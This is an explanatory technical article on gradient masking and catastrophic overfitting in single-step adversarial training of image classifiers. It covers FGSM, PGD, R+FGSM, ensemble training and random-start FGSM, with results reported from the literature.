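# Random input noise and local smoothing as remedies for gradient masking in adversarial training

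## What is gradient masking, and why does a linear approximation matter?

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient of a classifier's loss, which most attacks follow, no longer leads to the small input changes that would make the classifier err, although such changes exist. Tests that rely on gradients then overstate how secure the classifier is. The problem takes a particular form in adversarial training, the leading defence against such input changes. Versions that use less computation treat the loss as linear around each training image, and a network can lower its training loss by making the loss nonlinear there instead of becoming harder to fool.

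### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the altered input x′ be close to the original x under some measure of distance, and that the network misclassify x′. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The image network GoogLeNet recognised the panda in the original, but labelled the picture a gibbon after they changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

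A classifier turns an image into one score per class (the logits) and turns the logits into probabilities. The loss ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y, for an image x and network weights θ. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The same kind of backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the image, called the input gradient, g = ∇ₓℓ. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

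Researchers usually measure closeness by the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε caps that change, and the ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within the cap. This "ball" is a box, with one corner for each combination of raising or lowering every pixel value by ε. A common setting is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

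A network is robust at x if it predicts the same class everywhere in the ε-ball. Nobody can check every point, so researchers report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named budget. This figure is only an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% with one gradient step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

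### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single expression:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the point in the ball with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even at that point. In practice, one finds a perturbation for each image in a batch, then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed images.

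Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies that recipe if the attack finds a true inner maximum, because the weight gradient there gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly for typical networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, though the loss on adversarial examples did fall steadily in their experiments. The theorem gives no assurance when the perturbation is far from the maximum. Training then improves the network at the points the attack reaches, but not necessarily elsewhere in the ball.

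Every practical method approximates the true maximum, because finding it exactly is infeasible. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks inside the ball, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. The problem also differs for each image and changes whenever the weights change.

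### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approximation in common use comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who replaced the loss by a linear function. Near x, the first-order Taylor expansion is

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

with d the number of pixel values. The term ℓ(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. The constraint is −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for each pixel value separately, which means that each product gᵢδᵢ can be maximised alone. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε; if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Hence

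δ = ε · sign(g)

and the linear model forecasts a rise in the loss of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It takes one extra gradient computation.

The linear approximation also explains why invisible changes can do damage. Every term in the sum is positive, so the total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size lacks this effect because its terms mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of ±ε on each pixel left the error at 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% error may not reflect robustness to other attacks.

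### What curvature does to a single step

FGSM finds the worst point in the ball if the loss is locally linear, meaning that the input gradient is constant throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state this condition, which is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary. Each component of the gradient only needs to keep its sign throughout the ball, because the loss then rises steadily along every pixel axis towards the corner that FGSM picks. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, meets this weaker condition, so FGSM is exact for it, but FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact for deep networks.

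The next term of the Taylor expansion shows what goes wrong:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Suppose the loss bends downward along the FGSM direction s = sign(g), and let c = −sᵀHs be the strength of the bend. A step of size t in that direction changes the loss by t‖g‖₁ − ½ct². The loss peaks at t = ‖g‖₁/c and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

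As a made-up example, suppose an image has a loss of 1.0, t is measured in units of 1/255, and in those units ‖g‖₁ is 0.1 and c is 0.05. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.8 after a step of 8. The quadratic peaks at 1.1 after a step of 2, returns to 1.0 at 4, and falls to 0.2 at 8, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. Something similar happens in real networks whose training has gone wrong. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plots a network whose accuracy drops sharply under FGSM steps of 2/255 but stays high under steps of 6/255.

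Besides overshooting, one-step FGSM can miss changes in the gradient's sign, because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. To the same order, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ, so the best direction to move a pixel reverses when its entry in Hδ is larger in magnitude than its entry in g and has the opposite sign.

Both effects grow quickly with the budget. Doubling ε doubles the linear forecast and quadruples the quadratic correction. This fits the observation by Mądry and colleagues that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small. The error of the linear approximation is at most about ½λ‖δ‖₂², where λ is the greatest curvature in any direction and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, so its perturbation has length ε√d, the longest the ball allows.

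Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. These networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, so the second derivative of their logits is zero almost everywhere. The argument still holds for them because crossing kinks has much the same effect as curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that shorter perturbations have smaller linear approximation errors in these networks too. The error also depends on the direction of the perturbation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so FGSM's linear assumption tends to be less accurate in the direction it steps.

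### Measuring local linearity

Local linearity is how well the value and gradient of the loss at the centre predict the loss in the rest of the ε-ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it by the worst error of the first-order expansion:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ |

When γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear in the ball. No point in the ball can have a loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and the FGSM point has a loss of at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so the loss FGSM finds is within 2γ of the maximum. One gradient step is therefore nearly as good as an exhaustive search when γ is small, but the bound is too loose to be useful when γ is large.

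Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a different measure, called gradient alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at x and the input gradient at a random point in the ball, averaged over points and images. It equals 1 for a linear loss and is near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Computing it takes one extra gradient instead of the search for the worst point that γ requires, but an average over random points can miss a small region where the loss bends sharply.

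### Projected gradient descent

The obvious answer to curvature is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, PGD, does this by repeating

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + δ, y; θ)) )

where α is the step size and clipping cuts every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from δ = 0. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a ball of 8/255, starting from a random point. Each step needs the loss to be roughly linear over a distance of 2/255 only, and for a given curvature the quadratic error of such a step is a sixteenth of the error of a single step of 8/255.

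PGD is not guaranteed to reach the maximum either. The evidence for it is empirical. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Points with much higher loss could still exist, but gradient methods did not find any.

The only reason to keep using single-step training is that it needs much less computation than PGD. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch, and FGSM training needs two, one for the attack and one for the weights. PGD with N steps needs N + 1, so seven steps take about four times as much computation as FGSM training. Measured training times differ by a similar factor. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports training the same network on CIFAR-10 in 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the times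 were 8,109 and 28,575 seconds.

### Gradient masking and real robustness

When a gradient-based attack fails to raise the loss, either the loss is low everywhere in the ball and the network is robust there, or the loss is high somewhere in the ball but the gradient does not lead to it. The second case is gradient masking. The bound above distinguishes the two cases. If ε‖g‖₁ and γ are both small, no point in the ball has a loss much above ℓ(x). If ε‖g‖₁ is small but γ is large, the small gradient is not evidence that the network is robust.

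*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. The classifier's output is constant almost everywhere, so an attacker has no slope to follow, yet adversarial examples for a smoothed copy often fool the original. The paper generalises this into an attack that trains a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, computes adversarial examples on the substitute, and tries them on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) distinguishes black-box attacks like this one, in which the attacker can only observe outputs, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model.

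In one of their experiments, the two kinds of test gave very different results. They trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 (for pixel values between 0 and 1) and attacked it at ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Training at ε = 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%, nearly closing the gap. A survey from the same year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), concluded that hiding the gradient does not correct the network's wrong predictions.

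Masking can occur without a deliberate defence, or even without curvature. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballots, some networks were so confident that the gradient was exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Using a different loss function in the attack overcame the problem.

Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. Some defences include operations with no usable derivative. Others randomise the input or the network at test time, which makes a single gradient unreliable, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, seven relied on such effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two exceptions.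 The term has since been used more loosely. Qin and colleagues write "gradient obfuscation" for masking that a network acquires in training, which Athalye and colleagues had excluded from their term.

This acquired kind of masking is the danger in single-step adversarial training, because the weights affect both the network's answers and the quality of the attack, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called its abrupt form catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, the network suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining robust to the single-step attack. Pan (2026) measured this collapse batch by batch in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* and found that it ends in masking.

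Two remedies are meant to make the gradient reliable while keeping the single-step attack. The first adds random noise to the image before computing the gradient, so that the attack does not always start from the original image, the one point around which training can make the loss curve. The second adds a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises a loss or an output that is not smooth enough near the training images.

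## How does single-step adversarial training hide its own gradient, and how did a random step expose it?

At the end of 2016, single-step adversarial training seemed to work on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to the image classifier Inception v3. The trained network correctly classified 77.6% of clean test images, and 73.9% when a single-step attack changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The same network trained normally scored 29.5% under that attack. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues showed that the 73.9% was misleading because training had made the attack worse at finding damaging perturbations. Adding a random step before the gradient step recovered many of them.

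### The network that looked robust

Kurakin and colleagues did not use FGSM for this network, because they had found a flaw in it. When they trained and tested a network with FGSM at a budget of 16, it was 87.0% accurate on adversarial images but only 76.6% accurate on clean ones. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label in a simple and predictable way, and they concluded that the network could recognise the label from the perturbation. They named this effect label leaking. Their replacement makes no use of the correct label. It steps towards y_LL, the class that the network considers least likely:

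δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y_LL; θ))

They perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch and drew a new ε of at most 16 for every image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to perturbations of that size.

The multi-step version of the same attack cut the network's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 16, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues thought this weakness mattered less against a black-box attacker, whose examples have to transfer from another network. Between two copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights, FGSM examples transferred 56% to 58% of the time, while examples from the multi-step least-likely-class attack transferred only 13% to 15%. The attacks that defeated the network would therefore rarely work when built on another network, which Kurakin and colleagues described as indirect robustness.

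Tramèr and colleagues proposed that these numbers arose because the weak attack had become weaker. The more natural interpretation is that the network had become robust to weak attacks but stayed vulnerable to strong ones.

### Two minima of one objective

Single-step training takes the objective of Mądry and colleagues and replaces the maximum over the ε-ball with the loss at the FGSM point, x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(g):

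minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℓ(x_FGSM, y; θ) ]

Because the weights shape the attack as well as the network's answers, this objective has at least two very different global minima if the network is flexible enough:

- **A robust network:** ℓ(x_FGSM) ≈ maximum over the ball ≈ 0. FGSM finds nothing because there is nothing to find.
- **A network whose loss the linear approximation fits badly:** ℓ(x_FGSM) ≪ maximum over the ball. The loss is low at the one point that FGSM reaches and high elsewhere.

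Tramèr and colleagues called the second minimum degenerate. The training loss can be equally low at both minima, so minimizing it does not favor the robust network. Adding clean images to the batch does not help, because both kinds of network can classify them well. In the first version of their paper, they described the degenerate case as an undefended network whose gradient happens to point in a harmless direction. They also noted that training cannot move the network out of this state. Once the perturbations are easy to classify, the adversarial part of the loss is close to zero and has little effect on the weights.

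This is a stronger claim than saying the network overfitted to one attack. A network that had merely overfitted would resist the perturbations it saw in training, but those perturbations should still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tested the examples on undefended networks and found that the perturbations were weaker there too. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 38.0% and 30.8%.

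They compared this outcome to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend. The designers want a low loss everywhere in the ball, but the objective measures the loss at only one point, which depends partly on the weights. The comparison holds even if the network has nothing like a plan, because gradient descent lowers the objective as written, and the degenerate minimum is one of the places where it is low.

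### The evidence on ImageNet

The argument about minima shows only that masking is possible. To check whether it happened, Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and their own Inception ResNet v2 model, trained in the same way.

They first measured how close the single-step attack comes to the worst case. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after the single-step attack with the loss after a multi-step attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. Adversarial training lowered the ratio of the first to the second from 19% to 7% for Inception v3 and from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2. These figures are upper bounds, since the multi-step attack may also have missed the maximum. The ratio is low even for ordinary networks because their loss is already far from linear at a budget of 16/256.

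Adversarial training also made the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations less alike, lowering their average cosine from 0.13 to 0.02. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values, and two random patterns of plus and minus signs of that length typically have a cosine of around 0.002, so the ordinary network's 0.13 reflects real agreement between the two perturbations.

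The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, so a flat loss with a vanishing gradient was not the cause. On a linear loss, a larger gradient would normally make the step more damaging, but on this network the step did less damage. Plots of the loss around individual test images show that the surface bends sharply close to the image, so the slope at the image is a poor guide to the loss farther out.

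Tramèr and colleagues also counted the directions in which an image is vulnerable. For each of 500 correctly classified images, they searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were all partly aligned with the gradient and all fooled the network. On the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 such perturbations. On the adversarially trained network, at perturbation budgets of 10/256 and above, about 80% of the images had none, while most of the others had 90 or more. This split looks more like a gradient that is useless at most images and intact at the rest than a uniform gain in robustness, which would be expected to lower the counts generally.

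The clearest evidence came from transferred attacks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images under its own single-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the same kind of perturbation on four other networks and transferred it, the error was between 35.2% and 36.3%. A white-box attacker can also use transferred perturbations, so the worst-case white-box error must be at least as high as the black-box error. The white-box single-step attack was therefore missing perturbations that fool the network. The result also weakened the hope of indirect robustness, since single-step examples transfer well and the network was more vulnerable to transferred ones than to its own.

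### A random step before the gradient step

If the loss bends sharply only close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called the resulting attack R+FGSM. It has two stages:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓℓ(x′, y; θ))

The random step changes each pixel value by up to α and the gradient step by up to ε − α, so no pixel value changes by more than ε in total. Like FGSM, the attack computes one gradient, but at x′ instead of x.

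On a linear loss, R+FGSM would be weaker than FGSM on average, so if it beats FGSM, the loss cannot be linear. The random step would leave a linear loss unchanged on average, and the gradient step would raise it by (ε − α)‖g‖₁ instead of ε‖g‖₁. The ImageNet experiments used α = ε/2, which halves the expected increase. With that setting, a pixel value moves by the full ε where the two steps have the same sign and returns to its original value where they have opposite signs.

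Adding the random step made the single-step attack stronger on all five ImageNet networks. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256 on 10,000 test images, with every attack aimed at the least likely class. The two-step attack computes two gradients and has no random step.

| Network | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
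| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%, close to the 69.6% that the plain single-step attack achieves on the undefended network, so most of the apparent robustness was gone. The error rose because the attack computed the gradient at a different point, not because the gradient step was shorter. Kurakin and colleagues had measured almost the same accuracy under single steps of 8 (74.5%) and 16 (73.9%).

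The randomised attack beat the two-step attack on this network, 64.8% to 58.3%, although it uses half as many gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. That conclusion holds for only one of the two adversarially trained networks, because the two-step attack stayed ahead on Inception ResNet v2. The random step also made the ordinary networks easier to fool, by 6 to 10 percentage points, so some roughness near the data seems normal, and single-step training exaggerates it.

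The same experiments show that poor transfer to undefended networks, one of the earlier arguments, is only indirect evidence that the single-step perturbations were weak. Randomised examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled that network far more often than plain ones did, but they fooled Inception v4 less often (23.2% of the time, against 31.1% for plain examples). A perturbation can evidently become stronger on the network it was computed on and weaker on others, so the approximation ratio and the random step are stronger evidence than transfer.

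### A one-pixel example

A made-up loss with a single pixel shows how little it takes to mislead FGSM. Let the perturbation δ range over [−1, 1], so that ε = 1, and let

L(δ) = 1.2 + δ − 0.3 · sin(10δ)

The loss rises from left to right with an overall slope of 1 and a small ripple. Its highest value in the interval is about 2.36, at δ = 1. The gradient is L′(δ) = 1 − 3cos(10δ), which equals −2 at δ = 0. FGSM follows the sign of this gradient to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 · sin(10) ≈ 0.04, the lowest in the interval. The linear approximation predicted a loss of 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 there.

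If R+FGSM takes a random step of 0.3 followed by a gradient step of 0.7, the random step leads to δ = 0.3 or δ = −0.3. At both points the gradient is 1 − 3cos(3) ≈ 3.97, so the attack moves right. From 0.3 it reaches δ = 1 and a loss of about 2.36, the true maximum. From −0.3 it reaches δ = 0.4 and a loss of about 1.83, which is below the maximum but well above the starting loss of 1.2.

A two-step attack without a random start does worse. With steps of 0.5, it first follows the misleading gradient to −0.5. The gradient there is about 0.15, so the second step only reverses the first, returning to 0 and a loss of 1.2. Something similar may have happened to the two-step attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3.

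The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.3, but it changes the slope by up to 3. In general, a ripple a · sin(kδ) has height a and a slope of up to ak, so halving a and doubling k leaves the maximum slope unchanged. In principle, then, a network can reverse its gradient at an image while hardly changing its loss anywhere in the ball, and stay as vulnerable as before. The gradient at δ = 0 is also large, twice the underlying slope, which matches the ImageNet measurement that the gradient grew when masking began.

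The size of the random step matters too. The gradient has the wrong sign wherever |δ| is below about 0.12, so a random step of 0.1 would not escape that region. The sign is wrong again where |δ| is between about 0.51 and 0.75. A random step of 0.6 lands in that range, and half the time the attack then ends at δ = −1, exactly where FGSM did. Random starting points help if the gradient is reliable at most of them. Because the example has a single pixel and a regular ripple, it doesn't show how large the step should be on real images.

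### The first attempt to train on it

Training on R+FGSM, which escapes the masking, still left a network vulnerable to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on R+FGSM examples of the MNIST digits for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). It reached more than 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples, but 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

That is a poor result for an easy dataset. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are fully black or fully white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes almost all the effect of a perturbation of up to 0.3. When Tramèr and colleagues put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network, without adversarial training, a multi-step attack caused an error rate of at most 11.4%. The two experiments used different attacks, so the numbers are not strictly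 comparable, but the gap is large. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) also describes R+FGSM training as giving little robustness to multi-step attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues reported the failure without explaining it, but their argument about minima allows for it. The randomised attack still depends on one gradient, which depends on the weights. To keep the training loss low by masking, the network now has to mislead the attack at many possible starting points instead of one. This is presumably harder, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

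Input dropout, a different kind of input noise, did help one of the MNIST networks. It sets a random fifth of the pixel values to zero during training and does not count against ε. After FGSM training with input dropout, the network had an error of 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM, so the random step exposed no masking. Without input dropout, the same architecture had errors of 4.3% and 40.6% respectively, so its low FGSM error was mostly due to masking. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that the random deletions make the training perturbations more diverse, much as a randomised attack would. But they saw only a marginal difference in three other architectures, and they did not use input dropout in their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it significantly lowers accuracy there.

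### Ensemble adversarial training

The remedy that Tramèr and colleagues recommended has nothing to do with noise. The degenerate minimum exists because the network being trained also determines the attack, so they took part of the attack out of its control. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other networks, already trained and with fixed weights. The steps for each batch are:

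1. Pick a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
2. Compute single-step perturbations on the source for half of the images.
3. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

Distorting its own loss does not protect the network from perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. Because adversarial examples transfer, those perturbations should also approximate the inner maximum reasonably well. They add little computation per batch, since the fixed networks' gradients can be computed once and stored, but training took longer to converge (about 280 epochs for Inception v3, compared with 187).

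The next table compares the results at 16/256. The last column gives the highest error among 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Approximation ratio | Error under own single-step attack | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 19% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 7% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 2 fixed networks | 13% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
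| Inception v3, ensemble with 3 fixed networks | 18% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 17% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with 2 fixed networks | 14% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With three fixed networks, the approximation ratio of Inception v3 returned almost to its ordinary value. Its own single-step attack again did more damage than the transferred ones, as expected when the gradient is informative. Part of the rise to 43.3% came from the network training on its own perturbations in only a quarter of the batches. The random step gives a cleaner check, and after ensemble training the two-step attack was again stronger than the randomised single-step attack.

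A more reliable gradient did not make these networks robust to an attacker with full access. Their errors under white-box multi-step attacks and the randomised attack were similar to those of the network with single-step training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reaches the same conclusion. An undefended network has an approximation ratio of 19%, so a return to 18% only removes the masking added by training. The ratio measures how well a single-step attack works, so a network can score well on it and still be vulnerable.

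The case for ensemble training therefore rested on black-box attacks, for which Tramèr and colleagues had a theoretical bound. Let A_train be the fixed attacks used in training and A* a future attack. With probability at least 1 − p, for every network in the class considered, the error on A* differs from the error on the N training examples by at most

disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

The last two terms shrink as N grows, where R_N measures how flexible the class of networks is. The first term does not shrink, and it is large if some pair of networks would agree much more often on examples from one of the attacks than on examples from the other. Robustness therefore carries over to future attacks that resemble the training attacks, but the bound is of little use against a much stronger attack. Nobody can compute the first term for an attack that does not exist yet.

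The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 initially performed well, ranking first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% under other entrants' attacks. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the model scored 97.9% without any attack.

Later transfer attacks were stronger. Some added momentum to the gradient steps, and others averaged the gradient over shifted copies of the image or computed it on randomly transformed copies. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that exploits the structure of residual networks, in which each block takes an input z and outputs z + f(z). The derivative of a block is 1 + f′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection, the path that carries z forward unchanged. The attack multiplies f′(z) by a factor between 0 and 1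 at every block, so that more of the gradient comes through the skip connections. It needs no extra computation, and its perturbations transfer much better. Against an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, a standard multi-step attack computed on a 152-layer residual network succeeded 7.0% of the time. Averaging over shifted copies raised this to 38.2%, and adding the skip-connection method raised it to 44.0%.

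In an April 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues reported that their most robust network was 22% accurate under the best attack by Wu and colleagues. Its accuracy had stayed at or above 73% under the transferred attacks in their original tests. Ensemble training still helped somewhat compared with no defence, but they considered it superseded by multi-step adversarial training, which others had by then scaled up to ImageNet. They were also surprised that Wong and colleagues had achieved robustness comparable to that of multi-step training by training networks on an attack much like R+FGSM, with different step sizes.

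## Does starting from a random point prevent the collapse?

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a random start prevents the collapse in most short training runs if the noise can land anywhere in the ε-ball. It fails at larger budgets, in longer runs, and on some other datasets and networks. Wong and colleagues introduced this version, now usually called RS-FGSM (RS for random start), and discovered catastrophic overfitting while working out why other versions fail. Researchers still disagree about what the noise does.

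### Two changes to R+FGSM

The idea of a random start came from "free" adversarial training, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation PGD training needs. Free training repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The networks it trains resist PGD, even though its steps are as large as FGSM's. It carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, so each attack begins where the attack on some unrelated images ended. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for the leftover perturbation to suit the new images, and guessed that any nonzero start would work.

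They therefore tried plain noise. For each image, RS-FGSM does the following:

1. Draw every entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Take a gradient step from there: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + δ, y; θ)), with α = 1.25ε.
3. Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

This takes no more computation than FGSM training.

R+FGSM takes two steps of ε/2, so it changes a pixel value by either ε or nothing, while RS-FGSM can change it by any amount from 0.25ε to ε. In RS-FGSM, the gradient step is larger than the noise, so it always determines the direction of the change, and the noise affects only the size. For five in eight pixel values, the step overshoots and clipping reduces the change to exactly ε.

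On MNIST at ε = 0.3, networks trained on R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points. Training with uniform noise followed by a step of ε gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The wide spread for R+FGSM suggests that some runs produced robust networks and others collapsed, so the 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported probably reflects an unreliable method rather than one that always fails.

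### Results at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with several starting points and step sizes. The table shows averages over three seeds, with robust accuracy measured against the PGD-50-10 attack.

| Starting perturbation | Gradient step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
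| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD training, for comparison | seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as noise, which supports the guess that the starting point only has to be nonzero. But the step size matters just as much, since the random start gave no protection with a step of 16/255. In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10/255 and was 0% for steps above 11/255.

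Wong and colleagues concluded that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training. This holds if RS-FGSM is compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues published for PGD training, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker attack. PGD training on the same schedule as RS-FGSM reached 50.69%, more than four points higher than RS-FGSM. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap, with 51.14% for PGD training and 46.30% for the best of ten RS-FGSM runs.

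Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one graphics card. The PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises from zero and falls back to zero within a few epochs, and 16-bit arithmetic. With both, PGD training also reached 45%, in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack accounts for less than a threefold speedup. On ImageNet at 2/255, RS-FGSM reached 43.4% in 12 hours, and free adversarial training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

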